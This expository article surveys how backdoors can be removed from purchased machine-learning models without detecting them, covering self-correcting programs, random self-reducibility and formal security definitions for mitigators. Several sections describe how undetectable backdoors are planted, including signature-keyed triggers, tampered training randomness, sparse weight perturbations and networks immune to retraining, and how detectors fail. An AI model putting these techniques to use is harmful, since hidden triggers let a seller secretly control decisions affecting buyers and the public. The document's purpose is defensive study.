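# Removing Backdoors from Machine Learning Models without Detecting Them: Random Self-Reducibility and Fourier Learning

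## Why a backdoor might have to be removed without being found

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that lets the person who planted it control the model's output on chosen inputs, while the model works normally on nearly everything else. Training a good model takes data, hardware and expertise, so many organisations buy one from a specialist or download one from a public repository. This exposes them to backdoors, because they have only limited means of checking what they receive. Most defenders have tried to detect backdoors by inspecting a model's weights or searching for inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions in their field, that these attempts must fail for some models. A smaller body of theoretical work instead studies how to correct a model's answers without determining whether it has a backdoor.

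### A tax office buys a model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the central work on removing backdoors without finding them, gives a hypothetical example in which the IRS, the American tax authority, wants a model to screen tax filings. A human auditor examines each filing the model flags as likely fraud, and the rest go through without further examination. The IRS lacks the skill to build the model, so it buys one from a company named Eve. The model correctly judges 90% of filings sampled at random from the US population.

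Eve might have hidden a list of people in the model, so that it passes every filing from those she favours and sends those she dislikes to the auditors with high probability. Or she might have built the model so that any filing can be approved with some small change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". Finding the change that works for a given filing takes a secret key that only Eve holds, and she charges tax evaders to find it for them.

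Testing the model on random filings whose true status the IRS already knows does little to reveal the backdoor. Such a test measures average performance, which Eve has left unchanged. Her friends are a tiny part of the population, and a filing with the exact address quirk that triggers the backdoor almost never turns up by chance.

### The terms of the problem

In the theory, a model is a function f that assigns a label y to each input x. The defences are the same whether a neural network or a decision tree computes f.

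The *population distribution*, written D, is the probability distribution of the input-label pairs (x, y) on which the model has to perform: in the example, filings together with the fact of whether each is fraudulent. Nature fixes D, and the attacker has no influence on it. D may be noisy, in the sense that two filings with identical contents can have different true labels, so even the best possible model may make some errors. The *loss* of a model is its average error over D. For yes-or-no labels this is the probability of a wrong answer,

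L(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D,

and Eve's model has a loss of 0.1. Where the labels are real numbers, other measures take its place, such as the average of the squared error (f(x) − y)².

The defender has two sources of information. The first is *clean samples*, which are pairs (x, y) drawn from D independently of the attacker. These might be past filings that the IRS's own auditors have resolved. Their labels are trustworthy, but the defender cannot choose which inputs they cover. The second is *query access* to the suspect model, which lets the defender obtain the model's output on any input without seeing its code or weights, though the attacker may have corrupted that output.

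Goldwasser and colleagues then define a backdoor very broadly. Many different functions have a loss of at most some tolerance ε₀, and a backdoor is any procedure that adversarially selects one of them. For example, suppose the inputs are 20-bit strings, all equally likely, and the true labels contain no noise. A model with a loss of at most 0.1 can then be wrong on as many as 104,857 of the 1,048,576 inputs, and the attacker decides which ones.

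This definition does not depend on how the backdoor was planted. Poisoned training data, edited weights and rigged random numbers all produce a function chosen by an attacker. The 2024 paper claims that its abstraction reasonably captures all current and future backdoor attacks. The claim is broad, but it is hard to think of an attack on the model alone that the definition misses, as long as the model stays accurate on average. The definition does not cover an attacker who can also tamper with the clean samples or with D itself. The defender can check that the loss is low by estimating it from on the order of 1/ε₀² clean samples, and can return a model that fails the test to the seller.

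### What cryptography lets an attacker hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer may be able to find out very little. Their backdoors are of the second kind in the tax example. Whoever holds the key can take any input and compute a very similar one for which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Their work defines "undetectable" by a test in which an examiner receives one model, and a coin toss decides whether it comes from an honest training procedure or a malicious one that imitates it. The backdoor is undetectable if no examiner with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing time can guess which procedure produced the model with a probability noticeably better than one half. Any practical test that flags backdoored models therefore flags honest ones almost exactly as often. Like the security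 of encryption, this guarantee holds unless someone finds an efficient solution to a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

The strength of the result depends on what the examiner can see. In the *black-box* setting, the examiner can only query the model. The 2022 theorem shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, one of the mildest assumptions in cryptography), then every training procedure has a malicious counterpart that plants a backdoor undetectable in this setting. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The idea comes from digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing examples does not help, so an IRS that seized many of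 Eve's doctored filings still could not feasibly doctor a new one.

In the *white-box* setting, the examiner can read everything, including all the weights and the training data. Hiding a backdoor is much harder in this setting, and in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues could do it only for two restricted families of models, both with a single hidden layer. One family uses a technique called random Fourier features. The other consists of networks with random weights and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. In both cases, the malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

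Because of this last detail, a cryptographic proof that the seller ran the agreed training program on the agreed data doesn't protect the buyer unless it also covers the randomness. The buyer also can't count on removing the backdoor by training the model a little further. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) shows how to rewrite any neural network as another of similar size that computes the same function and that further gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

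The Fourier analysis behind one of the defences against backdoors is unrelated to random Fourier features, despite the similar names. It concerns functions of bits and how strongly they correlate with parities (whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even). Random Fourier features are a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method multiplies the input by a random matrix, takes cosines of the results, and trains a simple linear classifier on those. A backdoor in random Fourier features is therefore no objection to the defence.

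### The attacks in 2026

The white-box results were narrower than the rest of the 2022 work, and later papers have extended them. One early extension covers a broader class of networks, as well as language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a heavy cryptographic tool for scrambling programs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this approach remains far from practical and that it requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary trainer would add.

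Their own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, provided that the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much and the inputs are integers from a bounded range. This backdoor is of a different kind from the earlier ones. Its owner can shift any input a long way by adding a secret vector and still get almost the same output, and can use such pairs of inputs to produce false negatives. Nobody without the secret can feasibly find distant inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, and the owner's advantage grows roughly like 2 to the power n/m.

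The type of undetectability is new. The distributions of honest and backdoored models, weights included, are close in total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event), so unlimited computing power would not help the examiner. However, the bound on the distance is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, or something like 0.1 for a hundredfold compression, and an efficient examiner can gain an advantage of about that order. This advantage is small and shrinks as the compression grows, but it is not negligible by the usual standard of cryptography.

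Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. The original analysis did not cover how well an attacker could do without the key. Such an attacker can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a case closer to what people actually download. They take a trained image classifier, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and add a faint signal to some of the weights in its last layers. The signal lies along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, and random noise on the same weights hides it. Finding it is then at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly higher variance along an unknown sparse direction, which researchers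 believe is infeasible in the relevant range. In tests on the CIFAR-10 image collection, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is certainty.

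The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean one. Choudhary and colleagues rightly argue that the noisy copy classifies every input as the original does, so a sound detector has to pass it. A buyer could still refuse any model whose weights looked noisy without contradicting the theorem, but would turn away some harmless models along with the backdoored ones.

These backdoors have also been built in practice. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented one in ordinary Python with two standard numerical libraries. In their main experiment, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. The true key flipped 86.9% of predictions, against 48.9% for a fake key, and a better choice of one parameter raised the true key's rate above 99%. Six statistical comparisons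 of the backdoored and clean models, some on the weights and some on the outputs, found no significant difference.

This is thin evidence of undetectability. Collins and colleagues ran the same comparisons on two independently trained clean models to see whether the tests could detect a real difference, and found nothing there either. The inputs had at most 128 dimensions, and they acknowledge that nothing establishes cryptographic hardness at that size. They did not try an examiner who adapts each query to the previous answers. They also note that the attacker adds the same secret offset to every doctored input, so someone who logs the inputs might notice the repetition even if examining the model reveals nothing. The experiment does show that the mechanism works and that building it takes no special cryptographic software.

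In principle, any classifier can contain a backdoor that an examiner limited to queries cannot detect. For an examiner who sees the weights, the proofs cover only particular families of models, each under its own conditions. As of late 2026, nobody has shown that every network in use can contain a backdoor that such an examiner would miss. Still, a buyer who relies on detection has to hope that the seller did not use one of the known constructions.

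### Removal without detection

It can be possible to remove a backdoor, and be sure it is gone, without ever finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this in their 2024 paper to washing one's hands, an analogy they got from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. People can't see the germs on their hands, but they wash anyway because washing removes any germs that are there and does no harm if there are none.

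*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, lecture notes, April 2026) describes the defence as a *mitigator*, an algorithm that has query access to the suspect model and a supply of clean samples, and must give a good answer on *every* input, including those where the suspect model's answer is bad. "Good" needs a careful definition, since the mitigator is not guaranteed to give the true label everywhere. The notes also discuss prevention, in which the seller proves cryptographically that training was honest. This still needs much practical work for models as large as today's, and it would not stop a seller from using false data.

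The paper's mitigators work only if the true labels have a suitable mathematical structure, for instance if they lie close to a linear function of the input. The defender has to know or assume that this structure exists, but need not assume anything about the attacker's intentions or technique. The main idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. The defender queries the suspect model at random inputs related to the one of interest, where the model is probably right, and computes the wanted answer from its outputs. Randomized smoothing, a better-known defence, queries points close to the input instead, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

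A defender with enough clean samples can always throw Eve's model away and train another, so a mitigator is worth using only if it takes considerably less work than that. A *global* mitigator produces an entire clean model, using the suspect one as a hint about what to learn. The tax office would run it once and could then delete Eve's model. A *local* mitigator takes a single input and returns only the corrected label for it. This can take far less work, but the tax office would have to run the mitigator on each filing and keep Eve's model running for as long as it screened tax returns.

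## Programs that correct their own errors

Computer scientists in the 1980s worked on a milder version of the tax office's problem. Suppose a program P should compute a function f and is right on most inputs. Someone who needs f(x) for a particular x does not know whether P fails on it. Proving a program correct is usually far more work than writing it. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) adds that a proof does not cover faults in the hardware that runs the program, and that comparing P with a second program is risky because both programmers may have made the same mistake.

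In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) described a *checker*, which provides less than a proof that P is correct. It takes P and a single input x, runs P on x and on some other inputs, and decides whether P(x) is right. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) describes this as a way to gain confidence in software one input at a time. A grant abstract listed on Grantome gives the example of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks G and H are the same apart from the names of their nodes. If P answers yes and supplies the matching of nodes, the checker verifies the matching. If P answers no, the checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, renames the nodes of the chosen network at random, and uses P to find out which of the two it came from. A correct P always passes. But if G and H are the same, the renamed copy doesn't show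 which network was picked, so P fails half the time on average and has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

A checker can catch an error, but it doesn't supply the correct answer. In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990), Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced the *self-corrector*, a randomised procedure that can call the program P but never looks at its code. If P is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the self-corrector outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − β for *every* x, where the user chooses β. Not counting its calls to P, it must run faster than any program that computes f from scratch, since otherwise the user could just run that program. The rule that a mitigator must use fewer resources than training a new model has the same purpose.

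### Random self-reducibility

Self-correctors use a property called random self-reducibility. A function is random self-reducible if one can compute its value at any input from its values at individually random inputs. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, define the property through two efficient procedures. The first takes x and a string r of coin tosses and produces k queries, y₁ to yₖ. The second takes x, r and the values f(y₁) to f(yₖ) and outputs f(x) for at least three quarters of all strings r. Each yᵢ, taken alone, must have the same distribution for every x of a given length. In their more general version, a query may also depend on the answers to earlier ones.

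A single query therefore contains no information about x. Several queries together usually reveal x, but this is harmless as long as P is a fixed function, because its output on one query cannot depend on the others. A seller who kept the model on its own servers could compare the queries, work out x and choose its answers based on x. Cryptographers faced the same problem when studying how someone could use a powerful computer without revealing their data to it. One solution that Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe is to spread the queries over several physically separated machines.

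Random self-reducibility entered computer science through cryptography. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted encryption that would let an eavesdropper learn nothing about the original message from the encrypted one. For this they needed a problem that is hard for typical numbers, not just for a few exceptional ones. They used the problem of deciding whether x is a square modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Multiplying x by the square of a random number gives a new number that is a square exactly when x is, and that is otherwise random. A method that worked well enough on random numbers would therefore work on all of them, so if the problem is hard for any number, it is also hard for typical ones.

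Self-correction uses the same fact in the opposite direction. A program that is right on nearly all inputs contains enough information to correct its errors on the rest.

### Correcting a linear function

Linear functions on a finite group are the simplest case. A finite group is a finite set with an addition-like operation that can always be undone, such as the numbers 0 to n − 1 with addition that wraps around at n ("modulo n"). In the groups used below, x + y = y + x. A function f on such a group is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, as with multiplication by a fixed number modulo n.

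To find f(x), the user draws u uniformly at random from the group and computes

P(x + u) − P(u).

If both outputs are right, their difference is f(x + u) − f(u), which equals f(x). The query u is uniform because the user drew it uniformly. The query x + u is also uniform, because each group element z equals x + u for exactly one u, namely z − x.

Suppose P is wrong on 10% of inputs. Each query then has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer, wherever the errors lie. The chance that at least one of the two queries fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, even though the queries are not independent, so the result is wrong at most 20% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with fresh values of u and takes the most common result. With 15 independent repetitions, the majority is wrong with probability at most about 0.4%. An attacker who knows both x and the method cannot prevent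 this, because the attacker had to choose the errors before the user drew u.

The method tolerates any error rate below one quarter, because each vote is more likely right than wrong. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* use an error rate of one eighth and show that the number of votes has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/β. The number of queries doesn't depend on how complicated f is. Learning an arbitrary linear function of 1,000 bits exactly takes at least 1,000 examples, one for each unknown coefficient, whereas 15 votes take 30 queries at any input length. The method fails in this form over the real numbers, because adding x to a random point in a bounded region changes the point's distribution.

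### Errors that an attacker chooses

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues introduce self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on a randomly chosen 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user draws a random u and computes

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The inner calls produce x + u and y − u, and the outer call adds them, which cancels u. All three calls are right with probability roughly 0.85³, or 61%, and a majority vote over s repetitions is right far more often. The remaining error has two parts. The first comes from unlucky draws of u and shrinks exponentially with s. The second is the chance that P's random errors cluster on the calls that this particular x and y require. It shrinks exponentially with n, but repetition does not reduce it.

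An attacker can arrange such a cluster because the first inner call always has x as its first operand. Suppose Eve's program is correct except that its result is one too large whenever it adds a number to x. For n = 1,000 there are two million possible inputs (a million pairs of numbers, each with a plus or a minus), and Eve has corrupted 1,000 of them, or 0.05%. Nearly every repetition now yields x + y + 1, so the vote gives the wrong answer. The correction fails even though the error rate of Eve's program is 300 times lower than that of the program in the example.

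The faulty calculator in the lecture slides by Vafa and colleagues has a similar weakness. To compute 595 + 1431, the user repeatedly draws a random r and computes (595 + r) + (1431 − r), then takes the most common result. The correct total is always 2026, so an attacker only needs to corrupt additions with that total. Both examples explain the idea well for accidental bugs, but neither method would stop an adversary.

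The paper's mitigators choose queries that each, taken alone, have the same distribution as a fresh input from the population. If the model is wrong on 0.05% of the population, each query has a 0.05% chance of hitting an error, wherever the attacker put the errors. This condition is stricter than Feigenbaum and Fortnow's general definition, which requires only that a query's distribution not depend on x. The general definition is too weak here because it allows every query to fall within the same tiny set of inputs, and an attacker could corrupt that whole set while barely reducing the model's accuracy.

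For addition, one could try to meet the stricter condition by shifting both numbers by independent random amounts. But a user who can do the shifting reliably can already add, and has no need of P. The repair makes more sense for harder operations. To multiply x by y modulo R, the self-corrector that Warmbrand describes splits each number at random, x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and uses

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

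P computes the four products, and the user only adds and subtracts, which takes less computation than multiplying. Each of the four pairs is uniformly random on its own, so if P is wrong on at most 1/16 of all pairs, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4. Repeating this for 12 ln(1/β) rounds brings the chance of a wrong final answer below β. For a chance of one in a million, that takes 166 rounds, or 664 calls to P.

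### Polynomials over a finite field

The same approach works for polynomials, a much richer class of functions. Let F be a finite field, a finite set where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the integers modulo a prime. Let f be a polynomial in n variables over F with total degree d, and suppose P is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of all points. The user wants f(x\*) for some point x\*. Vafa and colleagues present the following procedure.

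1. Draw a random direction b, uniformly from all points of Fⁿ, and consider the line ℓ(t) = x\* + b·t.
2. Run P on the d + 1 points ℓ(1), ℓ(2), …, ℓ(d + 1).
3. Find the one polynomial p(t) of degree at most d that passes through the d + 1 answers.
4. Output p(0).

Along the line ℓ(t) = x\* + tb, f becomes a polynomial p(t) of degree at most d, with p(0) = f(x\*). Any d + 1 values of p determine it, so the user recovers p(0) correctly whenever all the answers are right. Each point ℓ(t) with t ≠ 0 is uniformly random, because multiplying a uniform b by a nonzero t and adding x\* only permutes the points of Fⁿ. The user never queries t = 0, where the point is always x\*, so the field must have at least d + 2 elements. Each of the d + 1 answers is wrong with probability at most 1/(3(d + 1)), so all of them are right, and the output is correct, with probability at least 2/3. Repeating with new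 random lines and taking the most common output brings the probability of success as close to 1 as the user wants.

For example, take f(x, y) = xy over the integers modulo 101, which has degree 2, and let x\* be (3, 5). If the random direction is (10, 20), the three queries are (13, 25), (23, 45) and (33, 65), and the correct answers modulo 101 are 22, 25 and 24. For degree 2, interpolation at zero uses the formula p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3). This gives 66 − 75 + 24 = 15, which equals 3 × 5, although the user never asked P about (3, 5).

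Coding theorists call this procedure *Reed–Muller local decoding*. The table of a polynomial's values is a codeword of the Reed–Muller error-correcting code, and P is a damaged copy of that table. Decoding is "local" because the user recovers one entry by reading only a few others. Learning a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables means finding up to 176,851 coefficients, but correcting one of its values takes four queries per line. The procedure tolerates fewer errors as the degree rises. The bound allows P to be wrong on 11% of points for degree 2, 3% for degree 10 and 0.3% for degree 100.

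According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, Beaver and Feigenbaum first used the construction to hide data from the machines processing it, and Richard Lipton first stated it in terms of polynomials. Lipton also applied it to the *permanent* of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in its entries, so n + 1 queries are enough to correct a program's answer. Computing permanents is also as hard as any problem in #P, a large class of counting problems. An efficient program for the permanents of nearly all matrices over a suitable finite field would therefore give an efficient randomised method for all matrices, and so for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists take this as evidence that permanents are hard to compute on average.

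*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended the method from finite fields to the rational numbers and to noncommutative rings, where the order of multiplication matters. The rational numbers are closer than finite fields to the numerical data used in machine learning.

Any yes-or-no function of n bits agrees with some polynomial of degree at most n over a larger field, and one can correct that polynomial with n + 1 queries. This does not make every function correctable, because the queries are points of the larger field and nearly all of them are not bit strings. A model trained on bit strings can't be expected to give the polynomial's values at those points, so the defender would need a different model from the one Eve sold. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also proved that NP-complete problems have no random self-reduction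 with all queries fixed in advance, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Testing whether a program is mostly right

A self-corrector relies on the assumption that P is right on most inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore paired it with a *self-tester*, which estimates P's overall error rate rather than checking its answer on a particular x. In Warmbrand's account, a self-tester has two thresholds. With probability at least 1 − β, it passes a program whose error rate is below the lower threshold and fails one whose error rate is above the upper threshold. It may pass or fail a program whose error rate is in between. For modular multiplication, the thresholds are far apart, at 1/864 and 1/16.

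The best-known part of the self-tester is the *linearity test*, which draws x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). A linear function always passes, and a function that rarely fails must be close to a linear one. MIT's lecture notes prove that if a fraction δ of pairs fail, and δ is below 1/16, then P differs from some linear function on at most a fraction 2δ of inputs.

The proof uses the self-corrector to construct that linear function, defining g(x) as the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y.

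- *Most inputs have a clear winner.* On average over x, a fraction δ of the votes P(x + y) − P(y) differ from P(x). For more than half of all x, then, fewer than a fraction 2δ of the votes differ, and g(x) = P(x). (The cases where δ is zero are trivial.)
- *Clear winners add up.* If x and y both have clear winners, combining their votes shows that x + y has one too, with at most twice the share of dissent, and that g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
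- *Every input has a clear winner.* Any x is the sum of y and x − y. More than half of all inputs have a clear winner, so for some y both y and x − y do, and by the previous step x has one as well, with dissent below 4δ. Since 4δ is less than 1/4, the additive rule applies to all pairs, and g is linear everywhere.

Wherever g(x) and P(x) differ, at least half the votes for x disagree with P(x). Only a fraction δ of all pairs fail, so g and P can differ on at most a fraction 2δ of inputs.

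The constant 1/16 can be raised to 2/9, but the notes use an example by Don Coppersmith to show that it can't go higher. On the integers modulo a large multiple of 3, let P(x) be 0, 1 or −1 according to whether x leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. The test fails only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2, which is 2/9 of pairs. Yet the closest linear function, which is zero everywhere, disagrees with P on two thirds of inputs. According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024), any test needs on the order of 1/ε queries to reject functions that differ from every linear one on a fraction ε of inputs, and the three-point test achieves this bound.

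P can pass the linearity test and still be wrong. A program that always outputs zero, for example, is linear and passes every time. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore added a second test, which checks how P's output changes when the input increases by one. For multiplication by y modulo R, the output should increase by y, which rules out the wrong linear functions. Both tests work without a trusted source of correct answers.

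A defender with clean samples can skip the self-tester and estimate the suspect model's error rate directly. About 6,700 samples are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points with 99% confidence, whatever the true function is. The linearity test is also stricter than self-correction requires. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs may fail the test on as many as 30% of pairs, well above the threshold of 2/9, even though self-correction still works easily.

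The linearity test can still help this defender check whether the true labels are close to linear. If inputs are uniform over a finite group, a model that disagrees with 1% of the true labels and fails the test on 1% of input pairs must lie within 2% of some linear function, so that function disagrees with at most 3% of the labels. Eve cannot fake this result, because any errors she adds worsen one of the two measurements.

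## What counts as a safe correction

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024; STOC 2025) count a correction as safe if the tax office could just as well have obtained the corrected model without Eve. This is weaker than requiring the exact value f(x) that the program should have computed, which is what a self-corrector aims for. The tax office has no such target, since its labels are noisy and even an honestly trained model gets some filings wrong. But the standard still requires more than low average error, because Eve's model already has that.

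### A model that owes nothing to the seller

In the paper's approach, *canonicalization*, the mitigator replaces Eve's choice among the accurate functions with a harmless one. Each population distribution D has a canonical distribution of clean models, G_ideal. G_ideal is defined without reference to the suspect model, and a model drawn from it has a loss of at most some tolerance ε₁. A mitigator is secure if its output has almost the same distribution as a draw from G_ideal, whichever accurate model Eve supplied.

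An honest training algorithm run on clean samples gives one possible canonical distribution. The model varies somewhat between runs, but the probability of each model depends only on D. Another is a uniform choice among all models with loss at most ε₁. If the true labels lie close to a linear function h, the canonical model can be h itself, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' basic result on linear truths.

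The canonical model is a standard of comparison in a proof, so nobody has to compute it. A defender who could easily obtain it would have no use for Eve's model.

Vafa and colleagues state the same idea with a *simulator*, a standard device in cryptography. The simulator is a procedure that has access to D but not to the suspect model. For every input, its answer must have nearly the same distribution as the mitigator's. If such a simulator exists, Eve's choice of model has almost no influence on the mitigator's answers, because nearly the same distribution can be produced without her model.

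### The order of the quantifiers

The formal definition has two more ingredients. The number n is the size of an input, such as its length in bits. The security parameter s sets how much effort the mitigator spends, and failure probabilities must be *negligible* in s, which means that they shrink faster than 1/s, 1/s² and every other inverse power of s. The function 2⁻ˢ does this, for example. A mitigator for a family of population distributions is then secure from ε₀ to ε₁ if

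- there is a negligible function μ such that,
- for every n and every population distribution D in the family,
- there is a canonical distribution G_ideal such that,
- for every s and every suspect model f with a loss of at most ε₀,

the distribution G of the mitigator's output meets two conditions. The dissimilarity between G and G_ideal is at most μ(s), by a measure that the defender chooses. And a model drawn from G has a loss above ε₁ with probability at most μ(s).

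In the definition, G_ideal is fixed before f, so a single canonical distribution has to serve for every accurate model that Eve might have sent. If the measure is total variation distance, the mitigator's outputs for any two of these models are within 2μ(s) of each other, so Eve's choice among them has little effect on the output. If G_ideal could instead depend on f, a mitigator that returned Eve's model unchanged would satisfy the definition whenever ε₁ is at least ε₀, because her model could be declared the canonical one.

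The order also determines what Eve may know. She can tailor f to the population, the mitigator's algorithm and the value of s, and f can be any accurate function, even one that no computer could find in a reasonable time. The guarantee therefore needs no cryptographic assumption. But the mitigator draws its random numbers and clean samples after f is fixed, so the guarantee does not apply if Eve has already seen the filings that the tax office will use as clean samples.

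The paper's global mitigator does not quite fit this order of quantifiers. Because G_ideal comes before s, the same canonical distribution should work for every s. But the proof takes G_ideal to be the algorithm's output when it queries the structured function h instead of Eve's model, and the distribution of that output changes with s because the algorithm uses more samples as s grows. Letting G_ideal depend on s would fix this without weakening security, since the defender sets s and G_ideal would still not depend on Eve's model.

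### Why retraining does not count

The two conditions still allow a useless solution, in which the defender retrains from scratch and declares the resulting model canonical. The match is then exact, and the loss is as low as the training can make it.

The defender could train a new model from scratch unless mitigation must take much less work than retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues state this requirement in their discussion, but their formal definition requires only that the mitigator run in time polynomial in n and s. Vafa and colleagues make it a third condition alongside security and accuracy. All three are necessary. Without security, the defender could return Eve's model unchanged, and without accuracy, it could declare every filing honest. Neither group specifies how much less work is enough, or whether to measure it in samples or computing time, so one has to judge each theorem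 by the sample or time bounds it gives.

A global mitigator takes only n and s and outputs a function g, while a local mitigator also takes an input x\* and outputs a label y\*. A global mitigator makes its random choices once, so the resulting model always gives the same answer to the same filing. A local mitigator makes new random choices for each question, so its answer to the same filing may change each time. The tax office could avoid this by fixing the random numbers and samples in advance, but it would then have to keep them secret. The guarantee for local mitigators covers each input separately, so someone who knew the random choices could search for an input on which they fail.

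### How close is close enough

The strictest version of the definition measures dissimilarity by total variation distance, so every event must have almost the same probability for the mitigated model as for a canonical one. Suppose a canonical model would approve a certain fraudulent filing with probability 3%. Under *total variation security*, the mitigated model approves it with a probability negligibly different from 3%, whatever Eve did. An event can also concern the whole model, such as every fraudulent filing having some small change of address that gets it approved. If this is very unlikely for a canonical model, it is also very unlikely for the mitigated one. The paper's global mitigator for Fourier-heavy truths meets this standard.

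For real-valued predictions, total variation distance is often too strict. If the canonical prediction of someone's tax bill is always $5,000.00 and the mitigator always answers $5,000.01, the distance is 1, the largest possible, although nobody would mind the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define *cutoff-loss security* for local mitigators, which allows a margin of error. It involves a single canonical function g_ideal and three numbers, ε, δ₀ and δ₁. The suspect model must miss the true label by δ₀ or more on at most a fraction ε of the population. The mitigator's answer y\* must then satisfy

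- *accuracy*: Pr[|y\* − y| ≥ δ₁] ≤ ε + μ(s), where (x, y) comes from D and y\* is the answer for x;
- *security*: for **every** input x\*, Pr[|y\* − g_ideal(x\*)| ≥ δ₁] ≤ μ(s).

Accuracy is averaged over the population and measured against the true label, while security must hold at each input separately and is measured against the canonical function. Because x\* comes after f in the definition, Eve may pick the input with full knowledge of the backdoor she planted.

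Suppose a model that predicts tax bills is off by $10 or more on at most 1% of filings, and δ₁ is $200. The mitigated prediction is then within $200 of the canonical one on every filing, including one that Eve has doctored, except with negligible probability. But on up to about 1% of filings, it may miss the true bill by more than $200, possibly much more.

For the basic linear mitigator, Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that Eve can fully control where in the $200 band the prediction falls. She could take almost $200 off the predicted bill of each of 10,000 clients, for a total of nearly $2 million. An optional third condition, *unbiasedness*, rules this out by requiring that the average of y\* over the mitigator's random choices equal g_ideal(x\*) at every input. The improved linear mitigator meets this condition if the noise in the true labels is benign. Even then, Eve may influence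 how widely the predictions scatter around the correct average.

Scatter in a mitigator's answers matters when the office acts on a threshold. Suppose it audits everyone whose predicted underpayment is above $1,000, and the canonical prediction for one filer is $1,050. A mitigator that returned $990 with probability 76% and $1,240 with probability 24% would be unbiased and stay within $200 of the canonical prediction. But the office would audit this filer only 24% of the time, instead of every time as it would with the canonical model. The definition permits this, though that doesn't mean Eve could cause it in any particular mitigator.

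### Blurring the band by rounding

As a partial remedy, the paper uses random rounding to convert cutoff-loss security into a weak form of total variation security. The defender picks a number β, sets α = βδ₁, and draws an offset b uniformly between 0 and α. If the mitigator's answer is y, the new answer is the largest multiple of α that does not exceed y + b. The new canonical model applies the same random rounding to the old canonical value.

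If the two values differ by less than δ₁, they round differently only when a multiple of α falls between them after the shift. The offsets that cause this have total length less than δ₁, out of a range of length βδ₁, so the probability is below 1/β. The total variation distance between the new answer and the new canonical one is therefore at most 1/β + μ(s) at every input. Rounding moves a prediction by at most α, so the bound on the error grows from δ₁ to (1 + β)δ₁.

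With β = 10, the distance is about 0.1 and the error bound is 11δ₁. In the tax bill example, δ₁ is $200, so predictions are rounded to multiples of $2,000. Suppose the canonical prediction is $8,600 and Eve has pushed the mitigator's answer down to $8,420. The canonical value rounds to $8,000 with probability 70% and to $10,000 with probability 30%. For Eve's value, these probabilities are 79% and 21%. Eve has changed the probability of each outcome by nine percentage points. She could not have changed the probability of any decision based on this one prediction by more than ten points, apart from a negligible amount.

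A distance of 0.01 requires β = 100, which raises the error bound to 101δ₁, or $20,200 here. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result weak because 1/β does not shrink as s grows.

This kind of rounding also doesn't reduce Eve's profit over many clients, because it preserves averages. In the example, the rounded answer averages 0.79 × 8,000 + 0.21 × 10,000 = $8,420, exactly the value she chose. Rounding does limit her influence on any single decision, so a tax office might well want it together with unbiasedness, which prevents her from making steady gains over many decisions.

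### What the defender can check and what it must assume

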